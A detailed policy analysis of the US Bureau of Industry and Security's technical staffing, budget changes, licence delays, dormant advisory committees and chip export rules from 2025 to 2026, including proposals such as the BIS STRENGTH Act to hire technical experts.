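The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not give a total for its engineers in its budget documents. The closest figure is in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, which counts 33 engineers, chemists and biologists who support enforcement cases. They determine whether the goods in a case needed a licence, testify in court and help investigators obtain warrants. The figure may leave out engineers who work only on licences, so the true total could be higher.

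Thirty-three people would be 15 percent of Export Administration, or about three for each of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List if BIS spread them evenly. In fiscal 2023, BIS made 3,411 rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence, which would be about two a week for each of the 33 if they shared the work equally. Technical staff also have duties outside their field. In its 2025 request, BIS complained that its policy towards particular countries relied on licensing staff who understood technology but were not regional experts.

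Export Administration paid its permanent staff $25.4 million in fiscal 2023, or about $133,000 per full-time employee. The 2025 request does not list engineers' pay separately, but it lists analysts and managers at $133,692 in grade 13, $157,982 in grade 14 and $185,824 in grade 15. Engineers with scarce skills can earn more at large chip companies, which often pay partly in shares. A hypothetical chip designer who earns $200,000 in salary and $150,000 a year in shares would give up nearly half of that income for a grade 15 job. Under the conflict-of-interest law, the designer would probably also have to sell the shares or stay out of cases that affect the company. Staying out would leave BIS without the designer's help on the company he or she knew best.

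Hiring rules also seem to slow recruitment. In 2022 Congress gave BIS $22 million in emergency Ukraine funding and let it hire temporary staff without the usual competition. BIS created 57 temporary positions and later used a special direct-hire authority to convert 56 of them to permanent jobs, including 30 in Export Administration. This suggests BIS can hire quickly when Congress relaxes the rules, but it got the extra money at the same time, so the effect of the rules alone is unclear.

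Security clearances add another delay. An engineer needs one to read BIS's background reports on foreign buyers, and a candidate with an offer from industry may not wait for it. GAO did not measure how long BIS takes to hire or clear anyone. At the end of fiscal 2024, however, only 14 of Export Administration's 218 positions were vacant, about 6 percent. Its main limit then was the number of positions it had, although the people filling them were not necessarily chip engineers.

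### Money withheld and staff lost

In the budget law for fiscal 2025, Congress labelled $20 million of BIS's $191 million as emergency spending, which becomes available only if the President agrees that it is for an emergency. On March 24, 2025, President Trump agreed to only part of the law's emergency money, and the White House budget office withheld BIS's $20 million, about 10.5 percent of its budget. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's appropriations committee, challenged the administration's authority to accept only part of the money, and that six Democratic senators called the decision illegal.

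The administration soon asked Congress for $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, the largest increase in the agency's history, which suggests it wasn't trying to shrink the agency permanently. Congress approved $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). That was $44 million more than before, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports strong chip controls, praised the increase in a letter to Congress.

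Most of the increase went to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement budget was $122 million, with 299 positions (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). In fiscal 2024 it was $86 million, with 247 positions. Enforcement received about $36 million of the extra $44 million, leaving roughly $8 million for licensing, rule-writing and everything else.

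Enforcement did need more investigators. BIS reported that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. But each new investigator makes more work for the engineers, who have to determine what the seized goods are and whether they needed a licence.

Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation, republished in Transport Topics, found from federal personnel data that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024. That implies about 530 employees before the losses, which is consistent with GAO's count of 585 positions, 52 of them vacant.

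Bloomberg's reporters also looked at LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and interviewed more than 20 people. They found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including several senior advisers and engineers. Some interviewees said that at least 15 licensing officers had gone. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 13 senior officials had left those jobs or been forced out, including the director responsible for chip licences, and nine of them had worked at BIS for a decade or more. The office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. These details are less certain than the personnel data, because the interviewees were anonymous and some had reason to be unhappy with their former bosses.

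The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. A person familiar with the bureau's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled and had not wanted to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. A White House spokesman said Trump had ended the practice of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" important decisions. Kessler made the same complaint about the previous administration in his testimony.

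It is unclear whether BIS met its July goal. Kessler testified that month about funded positions but did not say how many were filled. In October 2025, after the White House announced layoffs across the government, a senator had written to the Commerce Secretary asking for BIS's staffing levels (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). A letter to BIS from late July 2026 still cited Bloomberg's April article on BIS's staffing (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

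### Why licences took longer

Critics of the staff losses often point out that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, while members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell to allies such as Canada and Japan.

The 38-day average covers applications for everything from firearms to supercomputers, while the 76-day average covers only chips going to allies. The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that such chips need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day average reflects a small group of difficult cases, which may also have taken longer than 38 days in 2023. The association could settle this by publishing how long its members waited for licences for the same kinds of chips in 2023.

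Bloomberg's sources also said that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025. The administration blamed a 15 percent fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. If BIS had received and processed 100 applications in 2024, it would have received 85 and processed 75 in 2025, leaving a backlog of ten. The shutdown took up 12 percent of the year and could explain most of that backlog if staff did not catch up afterwards. But it began in October, so it can't explain why chipmakers waited 76 days in the first half of the year.

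A deliberate pause explains those months better than staff departures do. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) traced the pause to a review of export-control policy and reported that BIS had resumed work on some applications by about the start of March. Bloomberg found that the pause was still in effect that month. A pause that added 76 days to half of all applications would raise the average wait from 38 days to 76, even if nobody had left.

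Senior officials may also have become a bottleneck. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so three minutes on each would take Kessler at least five hours. The person familiar with the bureau said that the account of Lutnick's role was false and that tighter control had not caused a backlog. But in November 2026, former Commerce officials also complained of "micromanaging" under Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

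The staff losses explain less of the delay than they seem to. If Export Administration lost a fifth of its people while applications fell by 15 percent, each remaining employee had only about 6 percent more applications (85 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.06), which would not normally double the waiting time. But the average does not reflect which staff left. If the director of chip licensing and several experienced officers go, chip licences can slow down badly while the people who handle firearms licences keep up. The pause and the extra sign-offs probably caused more of the delay in early 2025 than the departures did, though the departures probably made the backlog harder to clear.

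Companies were still complaining in the summer of 2026. Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary, cites an August survey in which many US-China Business Council members that sell to China reported long delays. Of the members reporting long delays, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. To check such answers, BIS would need engineers who could compare the products.

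### How staffing affects the use of outside advice

Thin staffing makes BIS somewhat more dependent on outsiders. In fiscal 2023 Export Administration spent about $29.4 million on services from contractors and other parts of the government, and $26.1 million on its own employees' pay, excluding benefits. Much of the $29.4 million probably went on computer systems and administration, so it is only a rough sign of technical dependence. But BIS acknowledged in its 2025 budget request that the private sector had expertise and data skills beyond its own. A typical search for a company or group of interest, with usable shipping data, took BIS 59 hours.

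In the same request, BIS proposed cutting $3.9 million from its industry surveys to stay within spending limits. With fewer of these compulsory surveys, BIS has to rely more on what companies choose to tell it.

More engineers would only partly reduce this dependence, because they still couldn't see a product like Nvidia's A800 before its release. They would do more to improve how BIS uses advice. Someone has to ask the right question, notice what the answer leaves out and decide whether a laboratory should test it. An overloaded licensing officer has little time for this and will mostly hear from people who approach the agency. Staff departures make the problem worse, because a new director may not know which company's assurances proved false five years earlier.

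The evidence for this is inconclusive. Before the recent losses, BIS had already taken 21 months to convene its emerging-technology committee and made the errors it corrected in April 2024. With about the same number of staff, it also dealt sensibly with most of the technical comments on the 2022 chip rule. Leadership and priorities matter too, and since 2025 BIS's leaders have cut back their contact with companies. Still, the low head count probably hurts BIS's ability to judge advice more than it increases its need for advice.

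Kessler's criticism of his predecessors supports hiring more technical staff. If BIS used to approve licences too readily, its engineers need more time for each application. The 2026 budget may leave them with less time, because it added 52 enforcement positions, whose cases will need the same engineers, but little money for Export Administration. BIS has since asked Congress for more technical experts.

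## 2025 and 2026: advisory committees and company contacts are cut back

In March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told employees at an internal meeting to limit their conversations with companies. By June 2026 five of the agency's six technical advisory committees had disappeared from its website. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* gives the fullest account of how the cutbacks began. Many of its sources are anonymous, but BIS's calendar and notices fit what they said.

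### From hours to 36 seconds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cancelled three of the six advisory committee meetings it had planned for January to March 2025 and postponed two more, according to the calendar on an older version of its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page. A new administration might do this while it settles in, and the meetings did resume. The six committees met 13 times between April and September, and the public sessions in June still lasted hours.

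Several people told Export Compliance Daily that things changed after the committee on regulations and procedures met on June 10. In the public session, a BIS employee said the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, and exporters began to worry about what it would require. BIS's leaders may have objected more to the announcement than to anything the committee did, because they later required officials to get senior approval before giving updates in public sessions.

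By mid-September, the public parts of the last five committee meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with every phone line muted. The regulations committee's public session on September 9 lasted 36 seconds. The Department of Commerce (2025) had advertised two open hours for one of the five, the materials committee's August 7 meeting. BIS's notices also said that members of the public could make oral statements, but the muted lines prevented this. Several former officials questioned whether these sessions complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. BIS did not respond to the publication's questions.

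BIS then cancelled all seven meetings on the calendar from October 16 to December 9. Six of them fell during the government shutdown, which lasted from October 1 to November 12, so the shutdown could explain every cancellation except that of the December 9 meeting. But BIS may also have decided to shut the committees down. It had rescheduled some of the meetings it missed in the spring, and the calendar shows no new dates for these seven.

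### Whether the committees still exist

William Reinsch, who ran the agency in the 1990s, wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* in 2026 that its leaders had allowed the committees to "lie dormant." That is probably the most accurate description. On June 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed only two committees, one for emerging technology and a new one for deregulation. In late November it still listed only those two, with no upcoming meetings and no explanation of what had happened to the others.

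Taking a committee off a web page doesn't legally end it. In September 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* page still included all six original committees. It marked none of them as terminated, though it did mark another BIS advisory group, a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which ended on September 30, 2025. The department may be slow to update this list, since it leaves out the deregulation committee. But BIS renewed the chip and computer committee's charter in mid-2025, and a charter normally lasts two years. BIS therefore seems to have stopped convening five committees at some point between September 2025 and June 2026, without formally closing them.

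The emerging-technology committee probably survived because the 2018 export-control law requires it. The law also exempts the committee from the usual termination rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026).

The other committees are dormant, so no active committee is responsible for checking the current limits on chips, lasers or aircraft parts. In 2023, the chip and computer committee helped BIS explain its formula for total processing performance. If BIS changes that formula, it will need another way to get advice from engineers. H.R. 8284, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require BIS to appoint committees by topic.

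### Who sits on the two that remain

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* page listed ten members in March 2026. Six were academics, mostly in computer science or materials science, and one of them was also a company's chief technology officer. The other four were executives at Qualcomm, Applied Materials, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics. None came from Nvidia, AMD or Intel, whose AI chips many recent rules have targeted.

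This group is less one-sided than a committee of exporters, and at least the public can see who is on it. But the charter allows 50 members, and the ten it has can't cover AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing in any depth.

BIS renewed the charter in August 2026. Members need a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance, whereas the chip and computer committee required only a Secret clearance. Members must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. An outside engineer with one of these higher clearances could see intelligence on how the Chinese military uses its chips, which the university researchers of 1995 and most think-tank analysts could not. The disadvantage is that employees of defence contractors are much more likely than chip start-up founders to have such a clearance already. New members can work on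 less sensitive matters while they wait for one.

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, $252 million for exporting some of them to a company on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. A month later one of Applied Materials' vice presidents was on the committee's list of members. An engineer who develops the machines still knows how they work, whatever the company did wrong in selling them. The fine was the legal maximum, so the company evidently didn't get much leniency for having an employee on the committee.

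Much less is known about the Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will advise on rule changes that streamline procedures, reduce complexity and support compliance. In August 2026, the BIS page for the committee had "Coming soon" under both the description and the members.

The new committee's work overlaps with that of the dormant regulations committee, which reviewed the export rules and suggested updates "as needed." There are probably many rules that waste people's time, and the new committee may find some of them. But BIS has asked it to look for complexity, so it may miss loopholes that are simple. Using one limit instead of two would have simplified the 2022 chip rule and closed the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800, but a committee of exporters would have had little reason to propose that change.

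### Fifteen minutes on June 2

The emerging-technology committee met on June 2, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026), lists a public session from 9:00 to 9:15 a.m. and a closed session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m.

Members of the public had to register by May 27 and bring photo identification to the Commerce Department in Washington. BIS said there was no option to attend online, but a few lines later it told people who wanted to take part "virtually" where to write. The previous September it had planned to hold public sessions only online. One former official remembered two freight forwarders who had dialled in to an earlier session and raised questions that the committee's own members might not have. If the ban on online attendance held, they would have had to travel to Washington to speak, and all public speakers would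 share 15 minutes. People could also send written statements, which BIS would make public unless the sender requested confidentiality.

BIS planned to discuss government strategy and possible changes to export controls in the closed session. It encouraged participants to name emerging technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be." Professors may be more willing than exporters to give this kind of advice.

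BIS's legal reasons for closing the session were to protect trade secrets and to avoid a premature disclosure that would frustrate a planned action. BIS needed neither reason, because the 2018 law exempts this committee from the open-meeting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* for 2024 to 2026 contained the same exemption. So the 15 minutes were more than the law required. The former officials' legal doubts are stronger for the other five committees, which have no such exemption.

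The law requires the committee to meet at least every 120 days. BIS cancelled the November meeting, so the last one on the 2025 calendar was on August 1. If the committee didn't meet again until June 2, 2026, the gap was 305 days.

### Calling the under secretary

Kessler told companies that complained about slow licences to call him to get one approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for its April 2026 investigation, which Transport Topics republished. Reinsch similarly writes that the one reliable way to get action on a licence is for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Kessler whether he was reviewing applications himself and under what circumstances.

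BIS's annual report says its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, and that licensing officers "worked directly with companies" on applications. But one lawyer with semiconductor clients told Export Compliance Daily that calls and emails now brought "just radio silence." The first 16 weeks of that fiscal year fell under the Biden administration, and the total doesn't measure whether the answers helped. Companies that can't get a useful answer tend to ask again, which can raise the count.

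Calling Kessler can't replace ordinary contact with staff for most exporters. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or roughly 120 per working day. If one in 20 led to a ten-minute call, he would spend an hour a day on the phone, and if half did, he would spend ten hours. The offer works only if few companies use it, and those are likely to be companies whose executives or lawyers he already knows.

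These calls also leave less of a public record than a committee meeting, because they need no public notice or minutes. A registered lobbyist's call to Kessler counts under the lobbying law because he is senior enough, but a chief executive who phones once or twice a year usually doesn't have to register.

Cutting back open consultation has probably made large companies' influence more private without removing much of it. Timura and Toussaint list "private engagement" among the ways exporters can now press for changes, and suggest that companies present their sales as helping the administration's priorities, such as getting other countries to adopt American AI technology. Smaller companies, which relied more on the public sessions and on calls to licensing officers, have probably lost influence.

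The people in these conversations have also changed. Committees brought company engineers together with BIS engineers, often with competitors present. Kessler is a trade lawyer, and his callers are likely to be executives or other lawyers. They can discuss what a delay costs or how a sale fits the President's policy, but probably not whether someone could speed up a chip after delivery. BIS could end up with much the same pressure from companies but less of their technical knowledge.

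None of these accounts identifies a licence that BIS approved because someone called. Kessler may listen to the companies and then refuse them, and BIS has become stricter with some buyers.

### What secrecy protects

Kessler's main complaint is that BIS used to be too accommodating. He told Congress that too many businesses saw export controls as a cost of doing business. In its annual report, BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences involving companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. The first figure covers four years and the second only nine months, but the difference is still very large.

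If close relations with exporters caused those approvals, it makes sense to keep licensing staff at a distance from companies. Those relations are a weaker reason to shorten public committee meetings, because BIS decided the applications in private with the other departments, and people attending the meetings took no part.

Secrecy about unfinished rules is easier to defend, because it keeps companies from stockpiling or redesigning products early. In 2025 the government was also negotiating a trade deal with China, and a stray remark by an official could have complicated the talks.

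Even some people who used the public sessions doubted their value. Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, said that senior officials rarely came and that it was unclear whether BIS acted on what it heard. In June 2025 she urged BIS to replace or formally revoke the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports that BIS had said it would not enforce. She got no reply. About a year later, the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) found that the rule was still in the regulations, and BIS didn't formally remove it until November 2026. Laird said she would welcome closed sessions if decision-makers attended, but she didn't expect that to happen.

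Matthew Borman spent more than three decades at BIS before he left in 2025 to practise trade law. He said written comments on rules were the only other established mechanism for this kind of dialogue. Reinsch argues that BIS's experts can't keep up with technology from their offices, because many products last only a few years and their makers understand them best. Companies also see who is trying to buy their products illegally. Borman now has clients who benefit from access, and Reinsch is defending the way he used to run BIS, but both are right that BIS can't get this information from its own files.

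The cutbacks also reduce BIS's contact with foreign officials, who can tell it what their own companies make. Reinsch writes that BIS limited staff travel and announced that it would no longer attend meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that adopted the 2006 formula for computer speed. Timura and Toussaint write that coordination with allies has been reduced but not eliminated.

The best argument against the new policy is that it also limits contact with companies about rules already in force. Explaining those rules reveals nothing confidential, and misunderstanding them has become more expensive. BIS penalties, including criminal ones, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposes steps to keep compliance manageable while Commerce does more enforcement and talks less to industry. Jim Anzalone, who runs a trade consultancy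 in Florida, told Marine Link that there was "nothing official about what the policy is" or when the backlog would clear, which leaves companies to wait or look for someone who knows Kessler.

### The rule on subsidiaries

At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the rule that its employee had mentioned in June. Until then, putting a company on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries, so a listed company could keep buying through one. The new rule, usually called the affiliates rule, covered any foreign company in which one or more listed parties held a total of at least 50 percent. For example, if two listed companies owned 30 and 25 percent of a parts dealer, their combined 55 percent would mean that the dealer had to be treated as if it were listed too.

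Officials could judge the rule without much hardware expertise, but they had to know how many companies it would cover and whether an ordinary exporter could find out who owned its customers. It covered tens of thousands of additional companies. Timura and Toussaint cite a count of more than 20,000 in China alone by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Exporters got one day's notice. The work of checking owners fell most heavily on small and medium-sized firms without large compliance departments.

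The regulations committee was the obvious place to get advice on this, since its members apply such rules in their jobs. It had met in June and three weeks before the rule came out. BIS has not disclosed whether it asked members about the rule, or what they said in the closed sessions. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler championed the rule although career staff had warned him that it would be difficult to implement. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed this account, including the warning. The burden on small firms is consistent with such a warning, but almost anyone could have predicted that burden, so it doesn't prove that staff warned Kessler.

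Days after the rule appeared, China announced broad limits on American access to rare-earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, then agreed to a truce, and in November BIS suspended the rule for a year, about six weeks after it took effect. A committee of exporters would probably have warned BIS about the paperwork. It might not have foreseen the magnet restrictions, which were more a matter for diplomats and China specialists.

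The June announcement helped both honest exporters and evaders. Exporters who heard it had more than three months to start checking who owned their customers, while the rest had one day. But the owners of the hypothetical parts dealer would have had the same three months to sell 6 percent of it and reduce their stake to 49 percent. BIS could have kept the exact percentage secret while still asking exporters how they find out who owns a customer, and it could have given them a few weeks to comply after publishing the rule.

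### Who wrote the remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule. BIS may have been sharing credit or deflecting blame.

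Drafting had started by August, when The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group in the administration was working on the rule. The rule came out after what Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), called an "alleged espionage scandal" involving Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal, which may have sped up the work.

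NSC staff also led the work on the 2022 chip rule, but some of them were former chip researchers, and BIS's advisory committees were still active. By November 2026 the NSC's technology directorate had closed and BIS's chip and computer committee was dormant.

The Treasury does know a lot about one part of the rule. A licence can depend on where a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, and the Treasury routinely traces owners when it enforces sanctions and reviews foreign investments.

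Other parts of the rule require an engineer. The rule applies to data centres that supply a "significant" volume of computing power, so someone had to decide how much that is. If a Chinese company rented a modest number of chips from each of ten data centres, training one large model across all ten would be slow because the chips must keep exchanging results over long distances, but running a finished model would be easy because each data centre can serve its own share of the users. A sensible limit for training might therefore be much too loose for running models, and BIS says it is worried about both.

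There is no public record of whose technical advice the drafters took. BIS names no company, laboratory or committee in its press release. In the rule itself, it refers technical questions to the director of its own division for AI, computers and telecommunications. His staff may have supplied the technical definitions, but an agency would name a contact like this even if its engineers had not helped write the rule. Nothing public shows who proposed the exemption for recommender systems. It could have been a data-centre company with Chinese retailers as customers, or an official trying to keep the rule narrow.

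BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It gave chip factories fewer ways to show that a foreign designer's chip is not restricted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, says that people had generally expected some of the changes, but that the unexpected ones have major implications for many industries. The rule took effect on November 19, the day BIS published it, but data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Engineers who find a mistake in the rule have until January 18, 2027 to send a written comment, which BIS will make public apart from any trade secrets.

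## 2021 to 2026: proposals to build technical capacity

In its final report in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a network of existing research centres whose engineers BIS and any other agency could consult about export controls or foreign investments. Members of Congress, former officials and the administration have since proposed other ways to give BIS more technical help, and several of their proposals were before Congress in 2026.

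### Borrowing engineers from research centres

The commission meant federally funded research and development centres, which universities, non-profits and companies run for the government under long-term contracts, and similar centres attached to universities. Sandia and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which develops military electronics, are both federally funded centres. Federal contracting rules give these centres unusual access to government files and companies' confidential data, and in return require them to be free of organisational conflicts of interest.

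A network like this would help most with questions that a test can answer, such as how much an A100's performance would drop with slower links. The Energy Department's laboratories already review licence applications, but mostly for ties to weapons of mass destruction. With the commission's network, BIS could have taken a question about a draft rule to whichever centre knew the subject best.

BIS would still need someone who knew what to ask. If it had asked a centre whether the A100's link speed was 600 gigabytes per second, the centre would have said yes, and the A800 would still have gone on sale. These centres also work under contract, so BIS would need a bigger budget to pay them. If Defense or Energy paid instead, their own questions would probably come first.

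The centres aren't entirely separate from industry either. A subsidiary of Honeywell, which exports aircraft equipment, manages Sandia. The commission included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all large buyers of chips, though it's hard to see how a shared pool of engineers would favour them.

The microelectronics laboratory that the Energy Department was setting up in 2026 is the closest thing so far to the commission's network. It covers only chips, and the department's nonproliferation office runs it, so BIS doesn't decide what it studies.

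### An office to measure results

At a House hearing in May 2023, Kevin Wolf, who ran Export Administration until 2017, proposed an office in the Commerce Department to evaluate the effects of all its export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. The Treasury had recently created a similar office for sanctions. Wolf said many export-control decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data."

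After the 2022 chip rule, an evaluation office could have counted the A800s that Chinese companies bought, asked engineers how much the slower links reduced performance, and told BIS within a few months that the rule was restricting very little. It could also have checked companies' forecasts of lost sales and research cuts.

The office would find it harder to estimate what would have happened without a control. If China makes 300,000 AI chips in a year, the office would have to work out how many were made only because Chinese companies could no longer buy Nvidia's. An office inside Commerce would also be judging its own department's rules.

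H.R. 8287, a House bill, would partly avoid that problem by requiring the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well the chip controls on China are working. The bureau can use secret intelligence and has less reason than BIS to defend the rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April 2026 (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). But the bill would require only a report on the chip controls, while Wolf wanted a permanent office that collected data on every control.

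Other witnesses in 2023 thought BIS was too willing to approve exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of the agency, said its licensing staff were "pro-business" and needed a "complete culture shift." Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon official, complained that the government approved applications unless it had specific evidence that someone would divert the goods, and that such evidence was extremely hard to get. If they were right, more engineers would have made little difference, because an engineer can estimate how useful a chip would be to an army but can't decide how much doubt justifies refusing a sale.

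The culture at BIS has since changed, although the agency has added few engineers. It approved far fewer sales to companies on the Entity List in 2025 than it had under Biden. BIS can refuse a sale without knowing much about the product, but it needs technical knowledge to tell which refusals do any good.

### Twenty-five experts on higher pay

In January 2026, Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (H.R. 7003) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Shreve's office says BIS has persistent trouble recruiting and keeping specialists.

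The bill would let the head of BIS study each year which expertise the agency lacks and can't find through ordinary hiring. BIS could then appoint people with that expertise from outside the civil service, without the usual competitive examination or the preference for veterans. It could pay them up to the top basic rate for senior-level federal jobs, plus the normal local pay adjustment. Their total pay could not exceed the Vice President's.

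BIS could employ no more than 25 of these experts at a time. Each could serve five years, with one extra year if the head of BIS decided that national security or foreign policy required it. The hiring power would expire five years after the bill became law. BIS would have to report to Congress every year on whom it had hired, what they did and what difference they made.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expects each expert to cost about $390,000 a year in salary, benefits and operating expenses. In CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026), it puts the total at $45 million through 2031. Once all 25 are in place, that is

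25 × $390,000 = $9.75 million a year,

or about 4 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. CBO assumed that BIS would start recruiting in fiscal 2026 and fill every post by the end of fiscal 2027. That now looks optimistic, since fiscal 2026 ended in September with the bill still in Congress.

Twenty-five people would be a large addition to the 33 technical staff that BIS counts as supporting enforcement cases. The pay would also help with recruiting, although a designer who earns $350,000 in salary and shares would probably still take a pay cut, because CBO's figure includes much more than salary. Faster hiring might matter more to some candidates, but the experts would still have to wait for background checks.

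The bill lets the head of BIS decide the "needed occupations", so the experts don't have to be engineers. They could be economists, data analysts or people who know Chinese companies. BIS may need all of these, but the 25 posts would then add less to its knowledge of hardware.

The bill would not directly help BIS keep its current engineers. They are civil servants, so BIS could not appoint them under the new power. Some would train better-paid newcomers, which might persuade them to leave. Engineers at the Defense Technology Security Administration are also civil servants, so at least BIS could not use the bill to hire them away.

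### What happens when the experts leave

An engineer who joins BIS for five years will probably return to industry afterwards. A company that employs a former BIS engineer is less likely to misunderstand a rule. However, the engineer will also know how BIS sets its limits, which tests it runs and what it tends to overlook. That knowledge would be very useful to a company designing a chip to fit just under a limit.

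Neither the House bill nor its Senate counterpart adds a rule on the experts' later employment. The ordinary federal ethics laws on shareholdings and later lobbying would apply to them, and they could not work on a matter affecting a company that had promised them a job. But these laws generally don't stop a former official from helping an employer design products, and they can do little to stop an engineer from treating Nvidia leniently in the hope that it will hire him in three years.

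Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) in August. Their bill states that it does not waive federal ethics and conflict-of-interest rules, while the House bill states this only about background checks and qualifications. The Senate wording removes any doubt, but the difference is probably small because the House bill sets aside the laws on hiring and pay, not those on ethics.

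More usefully, the Senate version would require BIS to assess its long-term staffing needs for export controls every year. GAO had criticised BIS for lacking this kind of plan. The senators also dropped the optional sixth year, although a later clause still refers to it. The House bill has mistakes too. For example, its limit of 25 applies to experts appointed under subsection (b)(1), but that subsection sets the length of their terms and does not provide for appointing them.

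The expiry date may cause more trouble. If the bill became law in January 2027, BIS's power to appoint experts would end in January 2032. If BIS had filled all 25 posts by the end of 2027, nearly all the experts would have to leave in 2032, or in 2033 if BIS extended their terms under the House version, and BIS could not use the same power to replace them. Within a few months, it would lose most of what they had learned, unless they had trained permanent staff or Congress had renewed the law. Staggered appointments would spread out the departures, but BIS would get less help in the early years.

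### Engineers for enforcement

The administration has asked for engineers through the ordinary budget, and it wants them mainly to support investigations.

| Request | Positions | Cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 19 | $6.0 million | Support for enforcement cases |
| Fiscal 2027 | 38 | $11.7 million | Support for enforcement cases |

The 2026 request also mentions controlling sensitive technologies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the number 19 entirely by the growth in investigators. It said that its 33 technical staff supported about 150 criminal investigators, a ratio of roughly one to five, and that it needed at least 19 more to keep the ratio similar. But it was also asking for 193 more agents:

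- before: 150 ÷ 33 = 4.5 investigators for each technical employee
- after: 343 ÷ 52 = 6.6 investigators for each technical employee.

To keep a ratio of one to five, BIS would have needed about 36 more technical staff instead of 19. If Congress had approved the whole request, each engineer would have had to support nearly 50% more investigators, but Congress approved a much smaller increase.

Kessler told Congress that the 38 engineers and technical experts proposed for 2027 would also "support enforcement." BIS also wants 290 more agents that year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), or nearly eight for each new engineer. All 38 would belong to Export Administration, which would also get 40 people for investigations that can lead to import tariffs, but Kessler named no new positions for reviewing licence applications or writing technical limits.

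Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office, predicted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* that more technical experts would speed up investigations. He said that agents usually have to ask Export Administration in Washington whether a product needed a licence, and that many agents handle about 30 cases at once. Dunlap had left BIS that May to advise clients at Akin, Wolf's law firm.

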